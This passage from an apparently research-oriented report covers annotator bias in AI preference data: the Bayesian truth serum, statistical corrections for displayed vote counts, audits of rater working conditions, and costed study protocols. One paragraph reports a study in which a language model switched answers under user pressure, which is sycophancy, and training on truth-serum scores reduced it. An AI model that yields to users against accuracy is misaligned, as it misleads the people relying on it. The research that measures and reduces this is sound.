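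*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists several assumptions this argument depends on. Before consulting their own preferences, all respondents must hold the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and those beliefs must be the same about every respondent. Once the true distribution is known, one person's preference must provide no further information about another's. The group must also be large. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a choice between A and B but not a written explanation.

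Some evidence suggests that the Bayesian truth serum works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants according to their scores made their answers more truthful.

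The method can fail badly in small groups, where a few answers can change the shares a lot. If a single annotator predicts that nobody will choose B, the geometric mean of the predictions for B is zero, and the logarithm in the formula gives everyone who chose B an infinite score. The form therefore has to rule out predictions of 0% and 100%. Few annotators would understand the formula. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered more truthfully when the researchers did not explain a complicated payment rule. They suggest telling respondents that honest answers earn more and offering the details to anyone who asks.

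The truth serum also has to be used before annotators are told what others chose. If everyone has seen that 70% chose A, everyone can predict 70%. When the final share is also about 70%, both answers score close to zero and the reward for honesty disappears. The score also doesn't penalise annotators who have sincerely come to agree with the majority, because they are reporting their views honestly.

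Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the score to a language model instead of people. They sampled several answers from the model to the same true-or-false question, treated them as a group of respondents and trained the model on their scores. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%. A version of the truth serum designed for small groups did not reduce this kind of agreement, and Mytsyk and colleagues suspect this is because it gives no extra credit for rarer answers. If they are right, a developer who switches to the small-group version may lose the feature that discourages people from following a majority.

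### Correcting the data afterwards

A developer who has already shown peer information to annotators can try to subtract its effect. This requires a record of what was on each annotator's screen, including vote counts, suggestions, defaults and the order of the replies. The developer can then add an exposure term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + c × e)))

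Here e is 1 if the screen showed a majority for A, −1 if it showed a majority for B and 0 if it showed neither. Training estimates c, the effect of a displayed majority, together with the scores. The developer then uses only the scores.

In the earlier example, the score gap was 0.405 for blind annotators and 0.905 for those who saw a count for A. With both groups in the data, the formula attributes 0.405 to preference and 0.5 to the count. If every annotator saw the count, the data would fit a preference of 0.405 and a pull of 0.5 just as well as a preference of 0.905 and no pull. Distinguishing between these explanations requires blind answers or random variation in the counts.

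A single value of c is also too simple if close comparisons are easier to sway. The correction would then remove too little from close pairs and too much from clear ones. A developer could estimate separate values for close and clear pairs, but would need enough blind answers for each.

The margin of error needs correcting as well. Statistical software can allow for correlated answers by treating each annotator or team as a cluster, but the wider margin doesn't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example in which 20% of labels come from conditions that raise support for a reply by 15 points. This raises overall support by 3 points, however strongly the annotators' answers are correlated. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the labels provide only about as much information as 48 independent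 ones, so the shift is hard to detect.

Other corrections work without a record of exposure, but they rely on guesses about whose answers to trust. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) estimated how likely each worker was to label each item and gave less weight to labels from workers who were likely to label it. This helped when prolific workers were less accurate than others. On one dataset with two labels per item, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 76.9% to 80.9%. In simulations where prolific workers were more accurate, the correction made results worse. Without the true labels, developers usually can't tell whether prolific workers are more or less accurate than others.

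Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, prove a more general limit on methods that use only the labels. Two projects could produce exactly the same pattern of labels even though every annotator in one can tell which medical advice is safer and says so, while every annotator in the other follows a shared rule of thumb, such as choosing the longer reply. A method that sees only the labels has to treat the two projects alike, so it must be wrong about one of them.

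Rewarding agreement makes people more likely to give the answer they expect from others instead of the one they think is right. Della Penna and Reid give the example of translators who all expect one another to choose the word that sounds most like the original. If the employer keeps workers whose answers match, a translator who knows better has a reason to give the similar-sounding word. Including a small set of items with known answers removes this problem, because translators who follow the shared habit will get some of them wrong.

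Knowing the shared habit would also be enough. This is a strong argument for recording exposure, because a displayed vote count is a shared cue that the developer knows exactly. Preference questions have no answer key, so developers have to use blind answers instead. These can show how a similar group would have answered without the count, which lets a developer correct the total. But if an annotator never gave a blind answer, the developer can't recover what she would have chosen.

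### Auditing working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a different influence on annotators. They suggest that people who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. They present this as a hypothesis to test because most public evidence of such stress comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies.

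Companies seldom record annotators' state of mind, so the framework uses signs that ordinary records can contain, such as the share of an annotator's recent prompts that were sensitive, the length of her sessions, the gaps between her judgements, and sudden changes in labels around the time of new instructions. The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift with these signs after the analyst controls for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, and loses support if preferences stay stable.

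The same audit could check whether labels became more uniform when a company started displaying vote counts, although practice or new guidelines could have the same effect. To separate these causes, the company could turn on the display for different teams at randomly chosen times.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people without access to a company's records test the finished models. Their plan collects at least five replies from every model to each of 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. Analysts would measure features such as how soon a reply validates the user's feelings and how often it goes on to suggest practical help. This could reveal that models differ, but showing that annotators' working conditions were the reason would take records for individual raters or a controlled experiment.

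### A protocol for comparing replies

Suppose a developer wants to know whether showing annotators what others chose would change its preference data by five points. It pays annotators $15 an hour, and each comparison takes three minutes, so each comparison costs 75 cents.

Giving each annotator 20 comparisons is cheaper than recruiting 2,940 people for one comparison each, but it requires more answers because those from the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, each group needs about 2,870 answers instead of 1,470, or 144 annotators per group.

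| Step | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 20 blind answers to each of 100 pairs | True votes to draw samples from | 2,000 comparisons, $1,500 |
| Have 288 new annotators judge 20 pairs each, with a random half seeing five votes per pair | The size of the effect | 5,760 comparisons, $4,320 |
| Ask the blind half to judge six pairs again, with votes shown to half of them | Who switches, and in which direction | 864 comparisons, $648 |
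| Ask the informed half about six pairs again after two weeks, without votes | Whether the change lasts | About 600 comparisons if 30% drop out, $450, and a two-week wait |
| Record everything on each screen | The means to correct labels later | Programming time, and more data about workers to protect |

The developer should also draw five votes for the blind annotators, but not show them. It can then compare how often each half of the annotators chose the reply that its five votes favoured. The study would cost about $6,900 in pay.

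The training data should come from blind answers, which annotators give without seeing what others chose. This prevents annotators from learning from one another while answering, for example about a dangerous exercise that most of them missed. To recover some of that learning, the developer can have annotators discuss disputed pairs afterwards and answer again, and store the second answers separately.

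### A protocol for voting on a constitution

A public vote with 1,000 participants, each voting on about 38 statements, could use the following safeguards.

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ask participants to propose a rule before reading anyone else's | More duplicates and off-topic proposals for moderators to remove |
| Close the list of statements before voting, then show them in random order | A longer process, and more votes spent on weak statements |
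| Hide all results until a participant has finished voting | Participants can't follow the vote as it happens |
| Afterwards, have everyone vote again on eight statements, with a random half seeing the blind results | 8,000 extra votes, or about a fifth more of each participant's time |
| Publish the blind and the informed results | No single figure for the level of support |

The blind votes decide which rules pass, unless the organiser has announced in advance that the informed votes will. The second vote should open only after everyone has finished the first, so that the figures stay fixed. This means inviting people back, and some won't return. If most do, the second vote is large enough to detect an average change of five points across the eight statements.

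Comparing people who saw the results with people who didn't can't settle whether a single borderline rule should pass. In the earlier example, a rise from 82% to 85% in one opinion group was enough for a rule to pass. Detecting that rise would take about 2,400 people from that group who saw the results and another 2,400 who didn't. A more affordable option is to hold a new blind vote on the ten statements nearest the cut-off, along with a few that separate the opinion groups. If 1,000 new people voted on every statement, the margin of error in each of two equal groups would fall from about nine points to a little over three, but the organiser would have to pay for a second sample.
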